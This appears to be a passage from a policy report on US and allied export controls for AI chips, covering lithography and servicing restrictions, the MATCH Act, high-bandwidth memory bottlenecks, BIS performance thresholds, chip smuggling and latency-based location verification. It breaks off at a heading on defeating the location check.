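The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to block EUV sales to China, and ASML has not been free to sell its most advanced machines there since. The Dutch government also requires licences for some immersion DUV models. The US Entity List, kept by BIS, names organisations that exporters can supply only with a licence. It has included Huawei since 2019 and SMIC since 2020.

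These rules have gaps. Patel and colleagues report that, as of September 2025, ASML could still sell its NXT:1980 machines to China, even to some SMIC sites, although they are good enough for 7-nanometre-class chips. Japan and the Netherlands often adopted new American restrictions six months late or not at all, which gave Chinese companies time to stockpile tools. Chinese companies can also buy a machine for an older factory and later move it to an advanced one. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports that the sponsors of new legislation cite this as a reason to control whole companies instead of individual plants.

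Foundry rules depend on TSMC knowing its customers. US controls prohibit Chinese companies from having advanced AI chips made abroad, but Huawei's purchases through Sophgo show how a front company can get around the ban. A foundry has to find out who owns the customer, who will use the chip and whether the design matches its stated purpose. Unlike a seller of finished chips, it can compare the design with known accelerators before production.

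Foundries have introduced some customer checks and warning signs since the Sophgo case, but Patel and colleagues consider them insufficient. They believe that Huawei still used shell companies in 2025 to have TSMC make network switches and data-centre processors. If so, checks limited to AI accelerators would miss other chips that Huawei needs to build a cluster, and each order would also free some of SMIC's capacity for Ascends. Greater hardware diversity can make vetting harder because TSMC would recognise an order from Nvidia, but a new company with an unfamiliar design could be either a legitimate start-up or a front.

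### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would close several of the equipment gaps by law. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes two main restrictions. The first would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to any buyer in China. The second would cover all facilities of SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and would extend to spare parts and technical support for machines they already have.

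Chipmaking tools need constant servicing. Engineers from the Dutch toolmaker ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron work full-time in customers' factories, calibrating machines and replacing parts. American toolmakers are no longer allowed to do this in China's advanced plants, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still are, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains.

Under the bill, American officials would first negotiate matching controls with allies. The Senate version gives them 150 days, which could be extended by up to 90 (Zhang 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). If the talks failed, the United States would apply its foreign direct product rule to the foreign toolmakers.

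By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach a weaker version of the bill to the annual defence bill. Eastland reported for Bloomberg that foreign companies would need American permission to service restricted tools, whereas the earlier text would have banned the work. The effect will depend on how many licences the administration grants. The White House had given technical feedback on the bill but had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

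### How long the controls can hold

Lithography is the main reason to expect the controls to last. TSMC plans two more process generations by 2029, and Epoch AI expects TSMC's lead of about two to one in transistor density to persist through 2030. China cannot buy EUV machines and is unlikely to build competitive ones before then. A ban on immersion DUV sales would also limit how many new production lines China could equip for repeated exposure. Bernstein's analysts thought the original MATCH Act could freeze China's advanced capacity at its current level, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Νομοθεσία MATCH μπλοκάρει τις φιλοδοξίες της Κίνας στους ημιαγωγούς*.

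Huawei could still expand production considerably under a freeze at today's level, however. If SMIC devoted all of the 45,000 wafers a month estimated by Patel and colleagues to the Ascend 950, it could make almost 14 million chips a year under the assumptions in the example above. Each chip has about half the computing power of an H100, so these would equal about 7 million H100s, or 30 per cent of Nvidia's expected output in 2026. This is an upper limit, because SMIC has other customers and Huawei lacks the memory for so many chips. Even so, a limit on machine sales alone would do little to reduce Ascend production in the next year or two.

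Loss of servicing could have an earlier effect. Some experts cited by ChinaTalk think advanced tools would stop working within a year without foreign support, though ChinaTalk itself doubts that the factories would halt. Most service engineers are Chinese and could work for the foundries directly, and a Beijing company could supply some of the lasers for DUV machines. Other parts would be harder to replace, and nobody seems to know how quickly a shortage would cut production.

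ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines. ASML has an obvious interest in that conclusion, since China accounted for 29.1 per cent of its sales in 2025 and about 20 per cent in 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. The argument is still plausible for etching and deposition tools. Chinese versions are already at or near the standard needed for advanced chips, and foundries that can no longer buy foreign tools would give domestic makers more orders and experience. The argument is weaker for lithography, where China has had strong reasons to replace ASML for years and still aims for only five DUV machines a year. The restrictions would make replacing ASML more urgent, but the mirrors and light sources would still be hard to make.

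The MATCH Act's negotiation period of 150 to 240 days would also give Chinese companies another chance to stockpile equipment. They have used earlier delays between American and allied rules to buy years' worth of it.

It is harder to predict whether allies will consent. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said during a visit to Beijing in November 2026 that his government was trying to prevent the bill from passing. The United States could fine ASML or cut it off from American technology if it disobeyed, but doing so could disrupt the supply of machines to TSMC and Intel and so harm American chip companies. ChinaTalk expects the administration to enforce no more than the minimum.

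Taiwan's position is different because TSMC's most advanced customers are largely American, and TSMC would risk more by helping Huawei than it could earn. This gives TSMC a commercial interest in obeying the rules, but it still made nearly 3 million dies for Huawei.

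## High-bandwidth memory and packaging as shared bottlenecks

The dies that TSMC made for Huawei needed fast memory to be useful for AI, and that memory was also foreign. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in the Ascend 910C. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) reports that all leading accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so a shortage limits Nvidia and Google as well as Huawei.

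### How HBM is made

Computers normally keep the data they are working on in DRAM chips, which sit on the circuit board some distance from the processor. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is also DRAM, but its maker stacks 8 or 12 dies on a base die, and the stack sits right beside the processor. In HBM3E, the generation that now earns most HBM revenue, over 1,000 wires connect each stack to the processor. The number of wires, rather than the speed of each one, gives HBM its high bandwidth, which is the amount of data it can move per second.

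To build a stack, the maker etches holes through the DRAM wafers and fills them with copper to carry power and signals to the layers above. It grinds the wafers thin, adds tiny bumps of solder and bonds the dies together. SK Hynix melts the solder for a whole stack at once, while Samsung and Micron press and heat each layer separately.

The copper connections take up space. SK Hynix's HBM3 holds 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, compared with 0.296 for one of its ordinary DRAM dies. Stacking also raises the risk of failure. If each bond succeeds with probability x, a stack that needs n bonds works with probability of roughly xⁿ. At 99 per cent per bond, 92 per cent of 8-layer stacks and 89 per cent of 12-layer stacks work. At 95 per cent, the figures are 66 and 54 per cent.

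The bonding machines have also been a chokepoint. Hanmi, a South Korean toolmaker, supplied all of SK Hynix's bonding machines until SK Hynix placed a large order with a competitor. In April 2025 Hanmi withdrew its service engineers from SK Hynix's factories. Patel and colleagues thought that without them SK Hynix would have had to stop shipping its main products within months, if not weeks. The engineers returned after SK Hynix placed another small order with Hanmi.

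### Joining memory to the processor

An ordinary circuit board has no room for thousands of such fine wires. A packaging plant therefore mounts the processor dies and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, usually a thin piece of silicon with dense copper wiring. The plant then fixes the interposer to a base that connects to the board. TSMC calls its version of this process CoWoS. One of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs combines two large processor dies with eight HBM stacks.

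A packaging mistake can waste both good processors and good memory. Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent of Huawei's packages work. At that rate, Huawei would need parts for 125 accelerators to finish 100.

Packaging is a weaker point of control over China than memory. Foreign chip companies have sent packaging work to Chinese firms such as JCET and Tongfu for decades, and US export controls do not cover many of the machines used for packaging.

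### Why generating text depends on bandwidth

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the accelerator reads the model's weights from memory, along with stored data about the conversation so far, called the KV cache. For a single conversation, the speed therefore has an upper limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

#### Example – One model on three accelerators (illustrative model)

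If a model has 70 billion one-byte parameters and a 10-gigabyte KV cache, the accelerator has to read 80 gigabytes for every token.

| Accelerator | Bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Limit (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 1.6 | 20 |
| Ascend 950DT | 4 | 50 |
| Nvidia B300 | 8 | 100 |

The two Ascends have the same processor dies, so the difference between them comes entirely from memory. Each token takes roughly 140 billion operations, and the 950 can perform 10^15 a second at 8-bit precision, which is enough arithmetic for about 7,000 tokens per second.

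Serving several people at once makes better use of the processor, because it reads the weights once for all of them. With six such conversations, a 950DT would read 130 gigabytes per step and produce up to 185 tokens per second in total, or 31 for each user. But each conversation's cache takes up memory, and the larger version of the 950DT holds only 144 gigabytes. Models that predict several tokens per step, as DeepSeek's V4 can, may also exceed the speed limit for a single conversation.

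An accelerator can process all of a prompt's tokens together, so it does far more arithmetic for each byte it reads than when it generates an answer, and slower memory reduces its speed less. Bandwidth also matters for reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate sample answers.

### Three suppliers and one queue

SK Hynix took 50 per cent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 per cent and Micron 18 per cent, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. (The shares add up to 101 because of rounding.) These shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 3,900, which makes HBM slightly less concentrated than accelerator design, at about 4,600.

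HBM is still the better chokepoint, because Nvidia, AMD and Google all need memory from the same three companies. Two are South Korean and one is American, so to bind all three, the United States would need only South Korea's cooperation or a way to compel the South Korean companies.

The designers also compete for the same limited supply. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia will use 52 per cent of the world's HBM in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that SK Hynix told investors that demand was "overwhelming supply" and that shorter stacks would let it make more units with the same capacity. Even Nvidia is reportedly considering cutting the memory in its planned Rubin Ultra from a terabyte to perhaps as little as 192 gigabytes.

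### The US controls since December 2024

BIS (2024) made HBM a controlled item in its own right in a rule that took effect on 2 December 2024. BIS can control HBM separately because manufacturers make it apart from the processor and join the two later (AI Frontiers, *High-Bandwidth Memory*).

The US export control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) covers memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. For a stack covering 100 square millimetres, an assumed round figure, the threshold would be 200 gigabytes per second, and each stack in a Blackwell GPU delivers about 1,000. The law firm Thompson Hine notes that the control also applies to foreign-made HBM through the foreign direct product rule. It therefore covers HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix.

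Under BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, some companies based in the United States or allied countries can ship HBM without a licence if its memory bandwidth density is below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. At that limit, the same stack would deliver 330 gigabytes per second, far too slow for a current accelerator.

One important gap in the controls was the time allowed for compliance. BIS (2024) gave companies until 31 December to comply with most of the rule. Patel and colleagues, in their report on Huawei's production, estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in that month alone. They put China's total stockpile at 13 million stacks, of which 11.4 million came directly from Samsung. The stockpile is enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, which use eight stacks each.

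The other gap is that sellers may still ship HBM to China inside a finished accelerator if the accelerator is below the limits on computing power. Patel and colleagues described a trade in chip packages from which Chinese buyers unsoldered the memory. They later said they believed this particular trade had stopped after they exposed it. Epoch AI still assumes some smuggling, inferred from jumps in two distributors' revenue, but calls the estimate highly speculative. Reuters' sources say Chinese chipmakers are still looking for HBM through unofficial channels and may pay several times the normal price.

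### What memory Huawei has

Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign memory to run out in 2026. It reached its estimate of 1.5 million Huawei accelerators for the year by working out which memory each type of accelerator can use.

| Accelerator | Source of memory | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Memory other than HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
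| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Huawei would dispute the first row. It announced its own HBM for the 950 series in September 2025 and says the 950PR uses it, but has not named the manufacturer. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory is closer to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type of DRAM common in phones. In a picture said to show the chip, the memory modules are too far from the processor dies for HBM. The 950PR's bandwidth is also only half that of the older 910C, which supports Epoch AI's view.

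CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is the country's main hope for producing its own HBM. It has sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese chip designers and expects to begin limited production by the end of 2026. But only 20 to 30 per cent of its HBM3E chips are usable, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. One of Reuters' sources said CXMT's version performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation in tests.

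Forecasts of China's HBM output in 2026 varied widely. Patel and colleagues expected about 2 million stacks from CXMT, while an AI Frontiers article forecast 7 million from all Chinese makers, enough for about 600,000 accelerators after losses. (The article calls them dies, but its arithmetic works only for stacks.) Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 accelerators would require just under a million stacks. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware still found no Chinese company making HBM in volume, so the forecast of 7 million was almost certainly wrong, and even Epoch AI's estimate may be too high.

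The shortage should ease as CXMT converts ordinary DRAM production to HBM. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. On that basis, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM will shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. Huawei's output from Chinese HBM alone would still be about 1 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028, because Nvidia will get much more computing power from each gigabyte.

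How fast CXMT expands depends partly on American and Japanese tools. The most important ones make the copper connections through the silicon. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that CXMT could still buy advanced versions of these from Japan. They also thought it had stockpiled several years' worth of tools. New restrictions, such as those in the MATCH Act, would therefore probably take time to reduce its output.

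### Calculating the bottleneck

An accelerator is finished only when all of its parts are available. If D is the number of good processor dies, d the dies per accelerator, S the number of HBM stacks, s the stacks per accelerator, and P the number of accelerators that the packaging plants can complete, then

finished accelerators = the smallest of D/d, S/s and P

#### Example – More dies, no more accelerators

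The 910C needs two processor dies and eight memory stacks. Patel and colleagues thought that Chinese factories could make the dies for over 5 million 910Cs in 2026, but that CXMT would supply only about 2 million stacks. The table uses those figures and an assumed packaging capacity of 1 million 910Cs.

| Case | Limit from dies | Limit from memory | Limit from packaging | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
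| 10 million dies, 2 million stacks | 5 million | 250,000 | 1 million | 250,000 |
| Twice the dies | 10 million | 250,000 | 1 million | 250,000 |
| Twice the stacks | 5 million | 500,000 | 1 million | 500,000 |
| Six times the stacks | 5 million | 1.5 million | 1 million | 1 million |

In the first case, 9.5 million dies are left over. Doubling the number of dies only adds to the surplus, while doubling the memory doubles output. Once memory is plentiful enough, packaging limits output.

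SMIC could in theory make almost 14 million Ascend 950s each year if it used all of its advanced capacity for them. With four HBM stacks in each, as in the 950DT, a year's output would need about 56 million stacks, more than four times the whole stockpile.

The formula treats all stacks as interchangeable, but in practice they are not. Most of the stockpile is older 16-gigabyte stacks that do not fit the 950DT, so Huawei uses them to build more 910Cs. Designers can also change the number of stacks per accelerator or use another kind of memory.

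Reuters reported in September 2026 that Huawei and three other Chinese designers raised their prices by 20 to 50 per cent as memory costs hampered production. This supports the view that memory is the tighter limit. But Liang Wenfeng's opposing view, that China mainly lacks advanced manufacturing, could be right for the 950PR if that chip doesn't use HBM.

### Ways around HBM

Cheaper memory is the only alternative that already matters at scale. By Epoch AI's estimates, the 950PR makes up half of Huawei's accelerators in 2026 and accounts for about 43 per cent of their combined computing power but only 31 per cent of their bandwidth. A cloud company can use 950PRs to read prompts and save its HBM accelerators for writing answers.

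Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for large-scale inference and modern reinforcement learning. They forecast 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs with CXMT's HBM, which is close to Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 950DTs, but the 750,000 950PRs are additional. Slow memory is a poor choice for generating text, as they said, but they underestimated how useful it could be to split inference between two kinds of chip.

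Export controls on HBM can do little to prevent the use of LPDDR in accelerators, because CXMT already mass-produces LPDDR for phones. But generating answers still requires HBM, and Huawei's published plans through 2029 include no further accelerators with slower memory.

Developers can also design models that need less memory. If the model in the earlier example used half a byte per parameter and a tenth as much cache (DeepSeek reports a similar cache saving for V4), it would read 36 gigabytes per token instead of 80. The limit on a 950PR would rise from 20 tokens per second to 44, close to the 950DT's figure for the original model.

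Like better algorithms in general, the saving would make it harder to deny China a particular capability. It would not close the gap at the frontier, because Nvidia's customers would benefit too. Patel and colleagues also expect developers to use any spare memory for larger models and longer conversations.

Some accelerators avoid HBM almost entirely. Cerebras keeps data in SRAM, very fast memory built into the processor itself. SRAM takes up a lot of silicon. If each accelerator had 200 megabytes of it, the weights in the example would fill 350 accelerators. The design therefore replaces demand for HBM with demand for advanced foundry capacity, which China also lacks. Cerebras accounts for less than 2 per cent of the future capacity in Cembalest's table.

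Another option is to bond DRAM directly onto the processor, which allows connections across the whole face of the die instead of only along its edges. Tom's Hardware names PieceMakers as one company trying this for inference chips, and Huawei is also interested. The Chinese memory maker YMTC already uses a similar bonding technique in its storage chips, and most of the bonding machines are outside US export controls. But a large accelerator produces far more heat than a storage chip, and Huawei does not plan to stack processor dies in an Ascend until 2030.

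## Export thresholds that apply across chip designs

The United States defines a controlled accelerator by its performance, so a chip from a new designer can fall under the same rule as one from Nvidia. BIS can rate any chip if it knows the chip's speed and size. But two chips with the same rating may differ greatly in how useful they are for AI. The rating also has legal force only when US export law applies to the transaction.

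### How BIS rates a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. According to the official explanatory note, reposted by the customs broker Gomsa (2026), a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip works in several number formats, the highest TPP counts. The speeds come from manufacturers' claims in manuals and brochures. Exporters must use the speed for ordinary, dense data, not the higher speed manufacturers sometimes advertise for "sparse" data, in which the chip can skip zeros.

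The second measure is performance density:

performance density = TPP / die area in square millimetres

Only dies with modern three-dimensional transistors count towards the area, so a designer can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon from an old process.

Controlled chips appear in entry 3A090 of the US export list. Paragraph a covers the most powerful chips, and Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025) gives the thresholds for that paragraph. Paragraph b, which the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced in October 2023, covers less powerful chips. A chip falls under the entry if it meets both conditions in any row.

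| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The density test makes it harder to split a powerful chip into smaller ones. To stay out of paragraph a, a chip with a TPP just under 4,800 must have a total die area of at least 811 square millimetres. That is about the size of an H100, which has more than three times the TPP. A chip of that size would still fall under paragraph b.

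#### Example – One calculation for four makers

The figures for Nvidia, AMD and Google are the companies' published peak speeds. The figure for Huawei is the approximate peak used earlier.

| Accelerator | Trillion operations per second | Bits | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 990 | 16 | 15,840 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 16 | 20,912 |
| Google TPU, seventh generation | 4,614 | 8 | 36,912 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 750 | 16 | 12,000 |

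All four chips have a TPP above 4,800, so their density makes no difference. The H100 has a density of about 19, and the 910C, with 1,330 square millimetres of silicon, has a density of about 9. Huawei's newer Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, which gives it a TPP of 8,000. That is lower than the 910C's, but its density is slightly higher, at 10.

### What the rating leaves out

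**Number formats.** Suppose two chips each perform 1,000 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, but only one doubles its speed at 8 bits. Both have a TPP of 16,000, although the chip with the faster 8-bit mode is twice as fast for a model that uses 8-bit arithmetic. Adding a 4-bit mode that performs 5,000 trillion operations a second would raise either chip's TPP to 20,000 without making 16-bit training any faster.

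**Memory bandwidth.** The two versions of the Ascend 950 have the same TPP, but the 950DT generates text for a single user 2.5 times as fast as the 950PR because it has faster memory.

**Links between chips.** TPP measures the performance of a single chip, not the links between chips. Slow links can leave powerful chips idle in a large training run, while fast networks like Huawei's help make up for weaker chips.

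Ten chips, each with a total processing performance (TPP) of 1,590, together have about the same TPP as one H100, but none reaches the lowest threshold in the table. A machine containing all ten would also fall outside the matching entry for computers, which, according to Mondaq, covers only those with at least one chip over the limit. The approach is costly because ten small chips would need extra memory, power and networking. A separate rule on supercomputers may still apply to a large system.

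A newer rule, in force since November 2026, requires a BIS licence to supply listed chips to overseas data centres that provide Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as an aggregate TPP of 12 million, equal to about 758 H100s, 574 MI325Xs or 325 of Google's TPUs. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar estimate of 750 H100s or H200s. Adding up the chips' ratings lets BIS apply one limit to a data centre with mixed hardware. However, the licence requirement covers only chips and computers already on the export list, so it would not apply to a data centre filled entirely with weaker chips.

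The rating also doesn't account for software, so AMD's MI355X had the same TPP before and after the software improvements that made it usable for V4 Pro. This is partly an advantage for an export rule, because chips last for years and a limit based on measured speed would have to change with every software update.

### Chips designed to the thresholds

Companies can design chips to fall just below a published number, and BIS has revised its thresholds in response.

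The October 2022 rule covered chips that combined high processing performance with links of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 made for China with slower links. They did AI arithmetic as fast as the originals but fell outside the rule.

Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that a year later BIS replaced link speed with performance density as a criterion, so slowing a chip's links no longer avoided the limits. BIS also created a "gray zone" of chips that fall below the main limits but that exporters must report to the agency before shipping.

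Nvidia then designed the H20, which performs about 148 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. Its TPP of 2,368 is just under 2,400 and its density of about 2.9 is just under 3.2, so it falls outside paragraph b. Yet its memory delivers 4 terabytes a second, more than the H100's 3.35. With the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example of memory limits, an H20 could generate up to 50 tokens a second for one user and an H100 about 42. The H20 is poor for training and for processing long prompts, but the thresholds did little to limit its use for generating text.

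In April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set new terms for selling faster chips to China, including a limit on memory bandwidth. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100, while the MI325X is less than half a per cent below the TPP limit. Chips that meet the terms still need a licence, but BIS reviews each application on its merits instead of presuming it will refuse.

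The Bureau of Industry and Security also defined bandwidth so that exporters cannot leave out traffic to memory placed outside the chip's package. Even if a designer claims that the chip reaches this memory through an external link, the exporter must count the traffic as either memory bandwidth or link bandwidth. Applicants must also report link bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power use, although the new terms set no limits on them.

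An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment, so BIS does not have to rely entirely on manufacturers' claims. The policy covers only chips that were on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and applicants must explain any change to a chip's specifications since launch. A company therefore can't do what Nvidia did with the H20 and design a new chip for China to fit the limits.

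Export volume is also capped. The total TPP of a product's exports to China may not exceed half the total TPP of that product shipped to US customers. The cap applies to each product separately, so more competition raises the total that companies may sell to China. If US customers had bought a million H200s, Nvidia could export up to half a million. If they had also bought 200,000 MI325Xs, AMD could export up to another 100,000.

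### A cloud company's own chips

Google has installed most of its TPUs in its own data centres, but the export rules still apply when it sends them to one abroad, because an export is a shipment out of the country, whether or not anyone sells the goods. Google must check the TPUs' TPP, destination and eventual users, just as Nvidia must when it ships GPUs.

Whether Google needs a licence depends on where the chips are going and who will use them. Before November 2026, exporters needed a licence to ship advanced chips to about 40 countries and to companies headquartered in China and certain other places, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted shipments to American companies in those five countries if the exporter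 reports them. Google could therefore ship TPUs to its own site in Singapore without a licence, but shipping the same TPUs to a Singaporean cloud company would require one.

BIS had long advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export regulations, because the provider does not ship or transmit any hardware, software or technology to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the new rule as a significant exception to that advice. The exception applies to overseas data centres, so whether the same customer's access to a rented TPU requires a licence can still depend on whether the chip is in the United States or abroad.

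### Chips designed outside the United States

A foreign-designed chip may exceed every threshold and still be outside US law, because the foreign direct product rule covers it only if it depends on US technology. BIS therefore has to establish what technology the designer and the factory used, as well as how powerful the chip is.

Foundries and packaging companies matter because they handle a chip before anyone can test the finished product. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires them to presume that certain advanced chips fall under paragraph a and are for data centres. They can overcome this presumption in several ways, such as working with a BIS-approved designer. In November 2026, BIS reduced the options for designers from countries where advanced chips need a licence.

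The designer's home country therefore matters at this stage, even though the thresholds do not mention it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that designers based outside Taiwan and certain groups of countries cannot qualify as "authorized". This excludes Israeli companies, which face immediate disruption unless they already have the separate "approved" status. An Israeli start-up might have trouble getting even a modest chip made, because the foundry must presume the chip is powerful.

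Huawei's Ascend chips show how BIS tries to control foreign-designed chips that already exist. In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) warned companies about Chinese chips that meet the parameters of entry 3A090. The legal argument has several steps:

- The chip's performance puts it on the export list.
- Its designer or manufacturer probably used US software or equipment, which makes the chip subject to US rules.
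- Its design or production therefore probably needed a licence that the companies did not have.
- General Prohibition 10 bars people from dealing in an item if they know that a violation has occurred or will occur in connection with it.

The prohibition covers buying, financing, storing, using and servicing an item as well as selling it, according to the wording quoted in Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025). The guidance names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* interprets it as applying to people in any country and to comparable chips from other Chinese companies. On that reading, it also covers the Ascend 950 because that chip's TPP is 8,000. Crowell & Moring add that the usual licence exceptions do not apply.

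Because the prohibition depends on knowledge, the public warning has a legal effect. *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) stresses that BIS notified companies in the United States and abroad that these chips were likely to involve a violation. A company that buys Ascends after the notice would struggle to claim it had no reason for suspicion.

BIS's case is strongest for the older Ascend chips, whose dies TSMC made in violation of the controls. For chips made by SMIC, the case depends on the American equipment and software used to make them.

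It is unclear whether BIS has penalised anyone for using an Ascend since it issued the guidance. The guidance has not stopped Chinese organisations such as DeepSeek from using the chips openly. The threat of a penalty is more serious for a bank or cloud company outside China that also needs American suppliers. But Huawei cannot yet meet demand for its accelerators, so there have probably been few foreign sales for the guidance to deter.

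## Verifying where chips are when several firms make them

An export licence names a destination, but after delivery the seller often has only the buyer's word that the chips stayed there. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's AI computing power and three-quarters of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

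### Smuggling cases

Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of these H100 equivalents. The rest is an estimate of what went undetected, so the upper end of the range is much less certain than the lower end.

Smugglers usually work through a third country. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes the method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, then relabels them and ships them to China. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the US Justice Department charged three Chinese nationals in November 2025 with smuggling chips through Thailand and Malaysia, and three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle chips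 worth billions of dollars.

The men charged in March were affiliated with Super Micro, an American server maker. According to Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), the real servers had already gone to China, so the men allegedly deceived inspectors by setting up non-working replicas with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm.

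Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports Nvidia's statement that the chip diversion found so far is negligible compared with the capacity China already has. Epoch AI's figures contradict this, because the documented cases alone equal roughly a quarter of the computing power China bought legally or made itself.

### Measuring distance by delay

Satellite navigation is a poor way to locate a chip. GPS signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* adds that they are too easy to fake. Most proposals instead measure how long a chip takes to answer a message. They rely on attestation, a chip's ability to prove its identity with a secret cryptographic key stored inside it. The check has four steps:

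1. Before export, the maker records the chip's serial number, its approved location and a public key that matches the secret one.
2. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the signature back.
4. The server stops the clock and uses the public key to check the signature.

The random number prevents the owner from recording an old reply and playing it back. The signature prevents a different chip from answering. Since the signal has to travel both ways,

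distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time / 2

#### Example – A chip approved for Singapore

Suppose a landmark server in Singapore receives a valid reply after 10 milliseconds. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the chip is at most

200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 kilometres away.

The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there or on the Chinese mainland. A cautious regulator might assume that signals travel at nearly 300,000 kilometres a second, as they can over a radio link. This raises the limit to 1,500 kilometres, which still rules out China.

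The same reply would prove much less about a chip approved for a site 150 kilometres from the Chinese border. Even with a landmark server at the site, the chip would have to answer within 1.5 milliseconds to rule out its being in China.

The time the chip takes to sign the number and any network detours delay the reply, so a chip can seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. Each additional server gives another circle on the map, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test of this method on rented GPUs. Of 169 measurements, one implied an impossibly fast reply from a distant server, probably because the server's registered location was wrong. The software discarded that measurement because it conflicted with the others.

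A start-up has also tested the method on an Nvidia H100, using Google's data centres as landmarks. It located the chip to within 500 kilometres, according to Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct*. *The Chip Security Act*, CAIS Action Fund's defence of the proposed law on chip tracking, gives a much smaller margin of about 50 miles, which would probably require servers close to the chip. Either margin is small enough to show whether a chip is in Singapore or Shanghai.

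### How a smuggler could defeat the check

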